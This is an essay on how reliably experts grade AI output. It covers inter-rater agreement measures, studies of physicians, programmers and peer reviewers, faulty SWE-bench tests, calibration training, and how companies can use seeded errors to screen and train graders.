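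Igor Grossmann and colleagues reported a larger test in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023). In 2020 they gave 86 teams past data on trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction in the United States, and asked for monthly forecasts for the next year. On average the teams did no better than simple statistical rules or the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams with expertise in the subject did better than the others, as did those that used simple models and relied on past data. The pandemic made it an unusual year to predict, but policy analysts also have to make forecasts in unusual years.

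### Grading AI systems on politics and policy

A grader can judge immediately whether an AI answer is politically neutral, but no later event will show that the judgment was wrong. Researchers therefore usually measure how much graders agree with each other.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, had two experts independently judge AI systems' answers to political questions. The work comes from Forum AI, a company that turns experts' standards into automatic graders, so it has an interest in showing that experts agree. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa but also works with more than two graders:

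alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The experts reached 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral, based on about 160 test answers. They reached 0.65 on whether an answer leaned left, right or neither, based on about 100 answers that had failed the neutrality test.

If 100 of 160 answers aren't neutral, two graders who marked at random in those proportions would disagree on about 47% of the answers. An alpha of 0.72 means the experts disagreed on about 13%. Agreement on political lean fell just short of the company's minimum target of 0.67. With samples this small, though, both true values could plausibly be above or below that target.

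The experts followed detailed instructions, which the company had revised until people could apply them consistently. Under one rule, if a user asks for an argument for one side, making the argument counts as neutral and refusing doesn't. Two graders who know this rule will agree about a one-sided essay on the minimum wage even if both think a neutral system would have mentioned the other side. Their agreement shows that the instructions are clear, but someone could write equally clear instructions for a different idea of neutrality.

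Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among experts isn't objective truth, and that another panel might have set different standards. They are less cautious when they suggest, citing Kahneman and Klein, that fields such as intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may offer the regular patterns and feedback that skilled judgment needs. This seems too generous to whole fields, given how seldom intelligence organisations check their forecasts. The claim would be more convincing for factual accuracy, a third quality that the company plans to grade but has not yet reported results for.

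In another recent study of AI and policy, *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) built a tool that uses a language model to check whether the documents describing an AI system comply with laws such as the EU AI Act. To test it, they hired three licensed attorneys through a freelancing site to provide expert judgments. Each attorney compared 324 pairs of a legal article and a document section, scoring from 0 to 5 how relevant the section was and how badly it violated the article. The attorneys took 8.7 hours on average, or under two minutes a pair.

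The attorneys' intraclass correlation was 0.59 for violations and 0.64 for relevance, which is moderate agreement. Yang and colleagues treated the middle score as the right answer. If two attorneys gave a section 0 and 1 and the third gave it 4 because she had noticed a serious violation, the score in the answer key would be 1. The tool came within a point of the key on 94% of violation scores, but most pairs seem to have involved little or no violation, and the tool tended to score the serious ones too low.

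### What agreement between policy experts means

Policy experts might agree because they are right, because they had the same training, or because they want the same things from government. A high alpha is compatible with all of these.

Training can lead people to agree on standards that nobody has tested. Intelligence analysts learn norms for good reports. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, Mandel and Tetlock (2018) argue that these norms came largely from respected insiders whose advice the services never tested systematically, and they suspect that some of the norms make reports worse. Analysts who learned such a norm could agree that a report is good because they had the same training, even if the report is bad.

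Even shared norms don't guarantee much agreement. The editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* describes a study in which Marcoci and colleagues had people rate intelligence reports against the American services' official standards. Single raters were unreliable, and only groups of three or more produced reliable ratings.

Graders' shared values matter most when the question is partly about values. If every grader thinks that cutting poverty matters more than cutting taxes, they may all fail to notice when an AI memo assumes the same. Agreement between graders with opposing politics is better evidence that a memo is fair. It may even be close to what "fair" means, since a neutral briefing is largely meant to be one that both sides can accept. But both sides can accept a false statistic, so their agreement doesn't show that the memo is accurate.

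An employer can test for these explanations separately. To measure accuracy, it could give graders briefings with known errors, such as a misreported study or a cost estimate with a missing zero. To look for political bias, it could give some graders a memo supporting a tax rise and others a memo supporting a tax cut, with the same structure and equally strong evidence. If graders with one political leaning keep giving higher marks to the tax rise, and graders with the other to the tax cut, their values are affecting the marks. To see what training contributes, the employer could ask careful readers from outside the profession to mark the same briefings, and check whether the analysts find errors that the outsiders miss.

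## Physicians, programmers and scientific reviewers

A surgeon who removes an appendix can see the same day whether it was inflamed, but an emergency physician who sends someone home with a stomach ache may never learn whether it was appendicitis. A company hiring physicians to grade AI answers might choose either of them, though the surgeon has had much better feedback on that diagnosis. Feedback varies just as much among programmers and scientists, and often between one person's tasks.

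### Physicians

A dermatologist who suspects a mole is cancerous removes it and gets a laboratory report a week or two later. After a few hundred reports, she should know a lot about which suspicious moles are cancer. She learns less about the moles she leaves alone, because no laboratory examines them, so her feedback is selective, like an employer's. On the same afternoon she may prescribe a cream for a rash, and if that patient never comes back, she won't know whether the cream worked.

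Laboratory reports can be wrong too. A physician who learns from the reports of pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue samples, is partly learning another physician's opinions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists' agreement was about 75% for breast biopsies in general but only 48% for atypia, a borderline condition. Pathologists who looked at an atypia sample a second time gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

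Graders of medical AI usually have no patient to follow up, so researchers measure how often graders agree. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians read AI answers to health questions and decided whether each answer met a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Nearly every case had two graders, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

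The rate of disagreement varied with the type of criterion. Physicians split on 30.0% of cases about whether the AI had asked for information it needed, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals, and 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty. The other four types fell in between. Because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, two people marking at random at that rate would have split on about 35% of cases. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore a little under 0.4.

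Although some physicians were stricter than others about when to treat a patient for pneumonia, differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in the marks. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case or on chance. Replacing the strictest and most lenient graders would therefore do little to improve agreement.

Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was vague or left out something important. They split on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit a real medical doubt, but have to guess what a vague user meant. An employer could make such conversations clearer, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

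Borgohain and Mariathas also found no effect of grading within one's own specialty. They had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with Chinese medical cases. Two separate groups of physicians marked the same AI answers against 82,500 criteria. One group was mostly residents, who are still in training, and the other was mostly more senior physicians. Agreement between the groups averaged 0.77 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to the criteria an answer met and those it missed.

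This implies that the two groups agreed on roughly 77% of the criteria, about the same as the HealthBench physicians. But each group marked only about half the criteria as met, so they would agree less often by chance, and kappa is about 0.54.

Agreement also depended on which AI system had written the answers, ranging from 0.71 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.84 for DeepSeek V3.2. The groups often differed over plausible answers that left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or which drugs to avoid. An experienced physician may fill in such a gap without noticing it, but a patient may not be able to.

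Physicians leave a lot out of their own answers too. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases, other physicians found that the answers met only 34% of the criteria. Someone who grades an AI answer against what she would have written may therefore be much more lenient than the rubric.

*MedRealMM* (2026) compared physicians' marks with those of an AI judge, GPT-5, and the type of criterion made a clearer difference. Agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.92 on negative criteria, which presumably list faults to avoid, and 0.77 on positive ones, where the physicians tended to be more generous. Like kappa, AC1 corrects for chance agreement, but it estimates it differently. These figures don't show how well physicians agree with each other.

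### What programmers find out, and when

A programmer who misspells a variable name may get an error message within seconds. But if she builds a search box for an online shop and forgets to stop people from typing database commands into it, the box will still work for every ordinary customer. Two years later an attacker uses it to download the customer list, and by then she may work for another company. Bad design also shows up late, when somebody, often not the person who wrote the code, tries to add a feature and finds it takes a month instead of a day.

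Programmers can therefore have fractionated expertise, with excellent judgment about whether code runs and much weaker judgment about whether it is secure or easy to change. Maintainers, who decide which changes go into a shared software project, get better feedback because they have to keep working with the code they accept. But they seldom see how a change they rejected would have worked out.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared maintainers' verdicts with test results. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems graded by automated tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. All but 31 had passed the tests.

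METR estimates that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of their objections were about style, but others were that the change didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

That estimate adjusts for how strict the maintainers were with human work. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore counted an AI system with a 34% approval rate as reaching 50% of the human standard.

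Much of the disagreement behind the 68% was probably about finishing touches. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, and they lacked some of the automatic checks they normally use.

The study included only 47 human changes, so their true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. The approval rate of the AI system with 34% would then be between 43% and 63% of the human rate. The newest system in the study dates from 2025, and none of the systems could revise its work after comments, so the results don't show how often maintainers would accept current AI code.

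### Accepted and rejected AI code

Maintainers make many decisions about code changes every day, but these decisions are a poor answer key for an employer who wants to avoid hiring graders. According to *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects accepted 73.5% of AI changes meant to tidy up existing code. Many of the accepted changes added new problems that a code-checking program could detect, often while removing old ones. Some triggered security warnings that nobody visibly discussed. Such warnings can be false alarms, and a maintainer may have considered one without writing anything down.

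Rejections are even harder to interpret. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that most rejections of security-related AI changes came without feedback or because discussion had stopped. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers closed most of the changes they had labelled as AI slop without comment or review. A maintainer with hundreds of requests to read can't explain every refusal, so someone who later trains a grader on these records can't tell whether a change was rejected for a security flaw or because the maintainer lacked time to review it.

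Maintainers also treat code differently when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed code reviewers about changes that had passed the same automatic checks. When a change added tests, 79.5% would probably accept it from a human without asking for more explanation, but only 61.5% would accept it from an AI. The gap was largest for changes that reorganise code without altering what it does. There was no evidence that the gap depended on reviewing experience.

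This may be sensible caution, since METR's maintainers found many faults in AI code that had passed its tests. It could also be prejudice. A survey about hypothetical changes can't distinguish the two, but an employer could hide the author's identity, as METR did, and check whether the marks change.

### Faulty tests that experts had approved

Software engineers screened SWE-bench Verified before developers started to use it. In 2024 they reviewed 1,699 problems, with three people independently checking each one, and kept 500. They looked for tests that would reject correct solutions and descriptions that left out something a solver needed.

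They missed many of both. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

- In 35.5% the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution didn't need.
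- In 18.8% the tests were too wide and checked for things the description hadn't mentioned.
- Another 5.1% had other faults.

In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail the tests. Someone who had just read the original solution, which used that name, might easily find them reasonable. This may be one reason the first reviewers missed such faults.

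The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 are faulty. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% were, and now labels the set "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

METR's maintainers found far fewer unfair rejections. They reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of them. The two results are compatible because METR didn't concentrate on problems that a strong model kept failing, and because a change can be wrong even if the test is also unfair.

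The original reviewers had to judge the tests without seeing many people attempt the problems. The auditors could later use the model's repeated failures to decide where to look, much as AI systems helped to expose errors in FrontierMath. Having more reviewers probably helped too. If each reviewer had an independent 50% chance of noticing a flaw, all three in a group of three would miss it about 13% of the time, and all six in a group of six would miss it less than 2% of the time.

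Passing a test can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning referred to a setting that the tests required but the problem description did not. The model knew about the setting from the software's published release notes. A grader who saw only the finished code could not have known this.

### What referees learn

A referee may advise a journal to reject a paper because she thinks its main result is a statistical accident. If the journal rejects it, she may hear nothing more. The authors may fix the fault she found and publish in another journal, so publication there wouldn't prove her wrong. If the journal accepts the paper, years may pass before anyone repeats the experiment.

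It's also hard for her to learn whether she can recognise important work. Publication in a leading journal brings a paper more readers, who may cite it more often. So the paper can become influential partly because referees recommended it, much as the training raised the success rate of the applicants an unskilled selector had accepted.

Referees do get some quick feedback from authors' replies, which may point out that a referee misread a graph. But authors who want to be published have a reason to give in to mistaken criticism.

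Referees can also compare their reports with those of other referees, but this helps only so much because referees tend to raise different points. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found that a second referee raised only about 26% of the criticisms that the first had made. When one referee doesn't mention a point, the other can't tell whether that referee disagreed with it or overlooked it.

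Reviewers' overall verdicts vary too. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees still agreed more than they would have by chance. If both had picked a quarter of the papers at random, each would have rejected about three-quarters of the other's choices.

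### High agreement with a low kappa

Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers published in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms. They decided whether each was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and finally whether enough evidence supported it. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist judged the same criticisms independently.

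The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct for 84.7% of the human criticisms and 87.6% of the AI criticisms. Despite these similar percentages, kappa was 0.12 for the human criticisms and 0.47 for the AI criticisms.

Kappa is so low for the human criticisms partly because the scientists called about 90% of them correct. At that rate, they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance, like the two graders who each passed 90 of 100 answers.

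The published figures make it possible to estimate how the judgments divided, assuming that the first and second scientists called about the same share of criticisms correct:

| | Human criticisms | AI criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Both scientists said correct | about 470 | about 273 |
| Both said incorrect | about 11 | about 25 |
| They disagreed | about 87 | about 42 |

When one scientist called a human criticism incorrect, the other agreed only about 20% of the time, compared with about 54% for AI criticisms. The scientists mostly agreed about good criticisms, so the overall percentage doesn't show how often they disagreed about bad ones. For an employer who hires graders mainly to catch mistakes, the 20% and the 54% matter more than the figures in the eighties.

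Kim and colleagues preferred Gwet's AC1 to kappa because the ratings were so lopsided. For a yes-or-no judgment, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of "yes" ratings. With 90% "yes" ratings, that is 18%, compared with 82% under kappa. AC1 was 0.81 for the human criticisms and 0.84 for the AI ones, which Kim and colleagues describe as almost perfect agreement.

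That description is too generous, because two people who each approved 90% of criticisms at random would have an AC1 of 0.78. Kappa has a weakness too, because a few changed ratings can shift it a lot when so few criticisms are bad. The best solution is to report how often graders agree about the bad criticisms, or to give them a set with more bad ones.

The scientists may have found AI mistakes easier to agree on because each AI criticism was a claim followed by quoted evidence, while the human referees wrote more freely. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI systems, and this could have affected their ratings.

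The scientists agreed less often about importance. With three levels to choose from, they gave the same rating to about 60% of both human and AI criticisms. In the study, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the best human referee on each paper. But GPT-5.2 was less often correct than those referees (86% against 92%), so its lead depends largely on ratings of significance, which the scientists often disagreed about. The study covered only papers that the journals eventually published, so it can't show whether people or AI systems are better at recognising a paper that deserves rejection.

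### Experts who barely agreed at all

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, had two experts rate the overall quality of 21 AI-generated research analyses from 1 to 7. Each analysis was about using genetic data to predict which lung cancer patients would respond to immunotherapy. The experts didn't know which AI system had produced each one.

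The two experts' scores had an intraclass correlation of −0.15, so there was no sign that they agreed on which analyses were good. Averaging their scores didn't help, because averaging reduces noise only when the judges agree to some extent. Their scores differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point advantage of the AI systems that used the package of research tools the study was meant to test. Yao and colleagues work for the company behind the package, but they say plainly that the result doesn't confirm a benefit.

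The low correlation could have arisen even if the experts were skilled, because the analyses may have been too similar to rank reliably. Their average scores were 5.1 without the package and 5.5 with it. The experts might have agreed easily if a few terrible analyses had been included. Yao and colleagues also didn't check whether the genes in the analyses had any real connection with the disease, so we can't tell which expert was closer to the truth.

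## What graders learn from grading AI output

The two experts who scored the lung cancer analyses couldn't learn much from their disagreement, and graders of AI output are often in the same position. A lawyer who marks 500 AI memos in a year gets plenty of practice, but whether her marking improves depends on the feedback she gets.

A grader often gets no feedback on her marks. Sometimes the company tells her whether other graders gave the same mark, and sometimes a reviewer corrects her. The company can seldom tell her whether the memo she graded was right, because it hired her to judge that.

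### How professionals graded for GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes one large grading project in detail. GDPval is OpenAI's test of how well AI systems do real professional work, with tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI then recruited more people from the same occupations as graders.

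Graders received the original request, any attached files, and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which could come from a person or an AI system. They ranked the pieces and explained their choice in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders could sometimes guess which system had done the work, because OpenAI's systems often used em dashes and Grok's work occasionally included the name Grok.

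A grader's choice counted as 1 if she preferred the AI's work, 0 if she preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders with marks H₁ and H₂, agreement was:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Each pair of graders scored 1 if they made the same choice, 0.5 if one called a tie and the other picked a winner, and 0 if they picked opposite winners. The average was 70.8%, compared with the 50% expected if both graders picked winners by coin toss.

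Agreement was highest for the weakest AI systems. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that graders could more easily tell these systems' work from a professional's. Chance probably raised agreement too. GPT-4o beat the human only 12.5% of the time, and two graders who each picked it at random at that rate would agree about 78% of the time, ignoring ties. At GPT-5's 39% win rate, they would agree about 52% of the time.

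The researchers also took comparisons that GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts how bad its work was. In about 23% of these ratings, the expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. If the original graders had been told about these ratings, they would have known that another expert disagreed but not who was right. Some of the comparisons may have had no right answer, since graders also considered style and appearance.

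The task writers got better feedback than the graders did. An average of five people reviewed each task, and the writers revised it in response to detailed comments. Patwardhan and colleagues don't describe anything similar for graders.

### Why agreement is a poor teacher

If 20 of 100 AI answers contain a hidden error, and every grader catches the same five and passes the other 95 answers, the graders agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but miss 15 errors.

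A more skilled grader now joins them and catches 15 of the errors, including the five that everyone finds. She disagrees with her colleagues about ten answers, so her agreement rate is 90%. If the company pays or ranks graders by agreement, she will do better by not reporting those ten errors. Even if she reports them, being told ten times that everyone else passed the answer may persuade her that she is too strict, and so train her to miss errors she used to catch.

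### Seeded items

A company can avoid this by mixing in seeded items, which are answers with errors it already knows about, without telling the graders which they are. If it seeds 20 errors like those in the example, each of the original graders will catch about five. The company will then know that each grader detects about 25% of such errors, which it couldn't tell from their perfect agreement.

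The company can then show each grader what she missed, giving her the prompt, accurate feedback that ordinary grading lacks. It should also include some answers it knows are sound, because a grader who fails every answer will catch every error.

Twenty items give only a rough estimate of a grader's detection rate. A grader who catches five could plausibly have a true rate from about 11% to 47%. If she caught 25 out of 100, the range would be about 18% to 34%.

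The company also needs to seed errors that it discovered without relying on its graders, such as wrong answers to problems whose solutions it already knew, or code that failed after graders had approved it. If it seeds only errors that its graders have already found, it will use the five that everyone catches, and every grader will score 100%.

Someone could also plant errors by hand, for example by changing a date, but an AI system may not make the same kinds of errors. Suppose a grader catches 90% of wrong dates and 10% of misused court decisions. She catches half the planted errors if there are equal numbers of each kind. But if the system's own errors are 10% wrong dates and 90% misused decisions, she catches 18% of them.

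### Adjudication and written reasons

When two graders disagree, a company can ask a third person to read their reasons and decide who is right. This process, called adjudication, works best when one grader has missed something. A grader who reads that a statute in a memo was repealed in 2019, for example, can check the repeal and learn from her mistake.

But an adjudicator normally sees only disagreements, and in the example nobody disagreed about the 15 missed errors. The company could also have someone recheck a random sample of the 95 answers that everyone passed. A sample of 20 would contain about three errors on average.

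Writing down reasons may also help graders judge how sure to be, depending on which reasons they write. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had volunteers answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they were. Writing a reason against their answer slightly improved their calibration, but writing one in favour left them about as overconfident as before.

A more laborious version worked better. When people listed every reason they could think of for and against both possible answers, their overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. They spent about three minutes on each question.

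GDPval's graders explained their rankings. These explanations are useful to an adjudicator, but they may mostly have given reasons in favour of the rankings. A company could also ask graders for the best argument against each mark. It should test whether this helps, because in a study of litigators, those who listed reasons they might lose stayed just as confident.

Companies also train graders to apply a rubric in the same way, but graders can still disagree a good deal afterwards. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) had two education experts rate people's teamwork in conversations with AI teammates. After several rounds of such training, kappa between the experts was only 0.45 to 0.64. The experts were rating people rather than AI output, and the figures don't show how much they disagreed before the training.

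Globerson and colleagues tested their automatic rater more thoroughly. They told a language model to play a participant at a given skill level, then checked how close the rater's score came to that level. A company could test human graders this way too, although a model told to act like a mediocre teammate may not be convincing.

### Checking the answer later

Sometimes a company can find out whether an answer was right by running a program, repeating an experiment, checking a proof in Lean or waiting for the date of a forecast, as forecasting tournaments do. A grader could learn within seconds that a program they approved crashes, but will probably have left the job long before anyone can check a ten-year forecast.

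Such checks take time and money, so companies will probably make them for only some answers. If a company checks only the answers that graders passed, because those are the ones it plans to use, graders may gradually become too strict, like the employer who sees only the people hired. Checking a random sample of both passes and failures would avoid this.

The company should also keep the grader's original mark and reasons, so that she can compare them with the result when it arrives.

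### Whether feedback improves confidence

Graders could also state how likely each answer is to contain a serious error. Once the company knows whether some of those answers do contain one, it can score the estimates and show graders where they are overconfident. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) found that such feedback can work quickly. In the main experiment, people made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and got detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback.

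Koriat and colleagues report that overconfidence fell from 6.3 percentage points to 2.0 for 12 of these trainees. But the improvement carried over only modestly to several related tasks, and not at all to two others. Koriat and colleagues suspect that the trainees had mainly learned to adjust the numbers they gave. A grader should practise on the kind of work she will grade, since practice with trivia questions may not carry over.

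In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005), most of the feedback failed. Participants played lawyers who had to predict whether potential jurors supported assisted suicide for the terminally ill. They saw five facts about each juror, such as age and religious attendance, and some could also consult a statistical equation that was right about three-quarters of the time.

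In one experiment, some participants were told the right answer after judging each of 120 jurors. On the next 60 jurors, they were just as overconfident as people who had received no feedback. In another experiment, showing participants a graph comparing their average confidence with their accuracy made no difference to overconfidence either.

Sieck and Arkes then made the graph harder to ignore by having participants recall how confident and how accurate they had been, and work out how far to adjust their confidence. These participants were overconfident by 6 points, compared with 10 for people who got no feedback.

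Both groups were 74% sure on average, so the difference came from accuracy. The group with feedback consulted the equation for 68% of the jurors, compared with 48% in the other group, and got more answers right. When a separate group got the same feedback without access to the equation, they became less confident but no more accurate. Similarly, a grader who learns that she catches only a quarter of errors may get no better at spotting them by eye, but become more willing to run the code or look up the case.

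Training can also make people too cautious. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. When the analysts estimated a range for a city's population, they were overconfident before the course and better calibrated afterwards. But on true-or-false questions, they started out underconfident and became more so. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered the analysts' confidence without improving their ability to tell when they were right.

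A shorter course gave more encouraging results with forecasts of real events. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence. However, most grading doesn't provide a clear result every week, as football does.

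Sarah Lichtenstein later had doubts about such training. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". They pointed out that people who don't learn the outcomes as they go can expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent.

A grader's judgments often depend on the same belief, so they aren't independent. Suppose a lawyer is 90% sure that a certain kind of claim has a six-year deadline, and she grades 30 AI memos that give that deadline. She will be right about all 30 or wrong about all 30, so her accuracy on them can't be 90%, even if her confidence was reasonable. A company that counted them as 30 separate judgments could badly misjudge her.

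### When feedback makes people worse

Feedback doesn't always help people do a task better. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results from research on telling people how they were doing. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which would put a typical person who got feedback ahead of about 66% of people who didn't. But in more than a third of cases, performance got worse.

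Kluger and DeNisi report in a later summary that news of failure and news of success had similar effects on average, so bad reactions to criticism don't fully explain the problem. A review of workplace feedback by the Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa) also notes that several meta-analyses found highly variable effects.

These studies covered many kinds of task, so they can't show how often feedback would harm grading. A company could find out by giving feedback to a random half of its graders and comparing the two halves on new seeded items. The content of the feedback probably matters. Telling a grader that she ranks in the bottom quarter doesn't help her find the next error, but showing her the repealed statute she missed might.

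### When the AI system changes

Graders can also learn useful cues that soon go out of date. In the GDPval study, GPT-5 often lost because of bad formatting, and more than half of the PDF files it made contained stray black squares. The researchers then instructed it to convert its files to images and check them. The squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. A grader who had learned to treat black squares as a sign of careless work would have lost that cue, even though the model had not been retrained.

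Learning the new errors takes time. At over an hour per comparison, a full-time grader might complete 30 a week. If one in ten contained a seeded error, she would need almost seven weeks to see 20 such errors. By then the company might be using a newer model that makes different mistakes.

When the model changes, a grader's knowledge of contract law will still be useful, but her sense of where the system tends to go wrong may not be. The company can check by adding known errors from both the old and new models to the work she grades. If she catches 80% of the old model's errors but 30% of the new one's, she needs examples from the new model.

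Better models also make careless graders harder to notice. Someone who passes every answer catches no errors, but is right 80% of the time if 20 of 100 answers contain errors and 98% of the time if only two do. Seeded items therefore become more important as real errors become rarer.

### A short screening procedure

Before hiring a grader, a company can list the judgments the work requires, ask what feedback the candidate has had on each, and then test the candidate on cases with known answers. For an accountant who will grade AI-written financial reports, the list might look like this:

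| Judgment | Feedback an accountant may have had | Test with a known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the figures add up? | The totals fail to match the same day | Reports with a wrong total |
| Is each sale in the right year? | An auditor questions it some months later | Reports that companies later had to correct |
| Are there signs of fraud? | Rarely any, because most fraud stays hidden | Accounts from companies where investigators later proved fraud |
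| Will the company run out of cash within a year? | Good, if the accountant kept track of past clients | Old accounts from companies that failed and companies that survived |

The interview should go through the judgments one at a time. For the test, the company should remove names and other details from the old accounts, so that the candidate can't simply remember which businesses failed.

The test should mix sound work with errors from the AI system the candidate will grade, in an unpredictable order. Candidates should say how sure they are of each mark. If the test has 20 faulty reports, someone who catches half of such errors on average has only about a 2% chance of catching 15 or more, so a score that high is good evidence of skill.

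A candidate could need more than a week to grade forty full reports, half of which are sound. Shorter extracts would save time, but errors are easier to find in them because there is less text to search, so the test should include at least a few complete reports.

Some judgments, such as whether a report is pleasant to read, have no known answer to check them against. The company can still measure how often graders agree on them, but it should record those marks as opinions and keep them separate from marks for accuracy.
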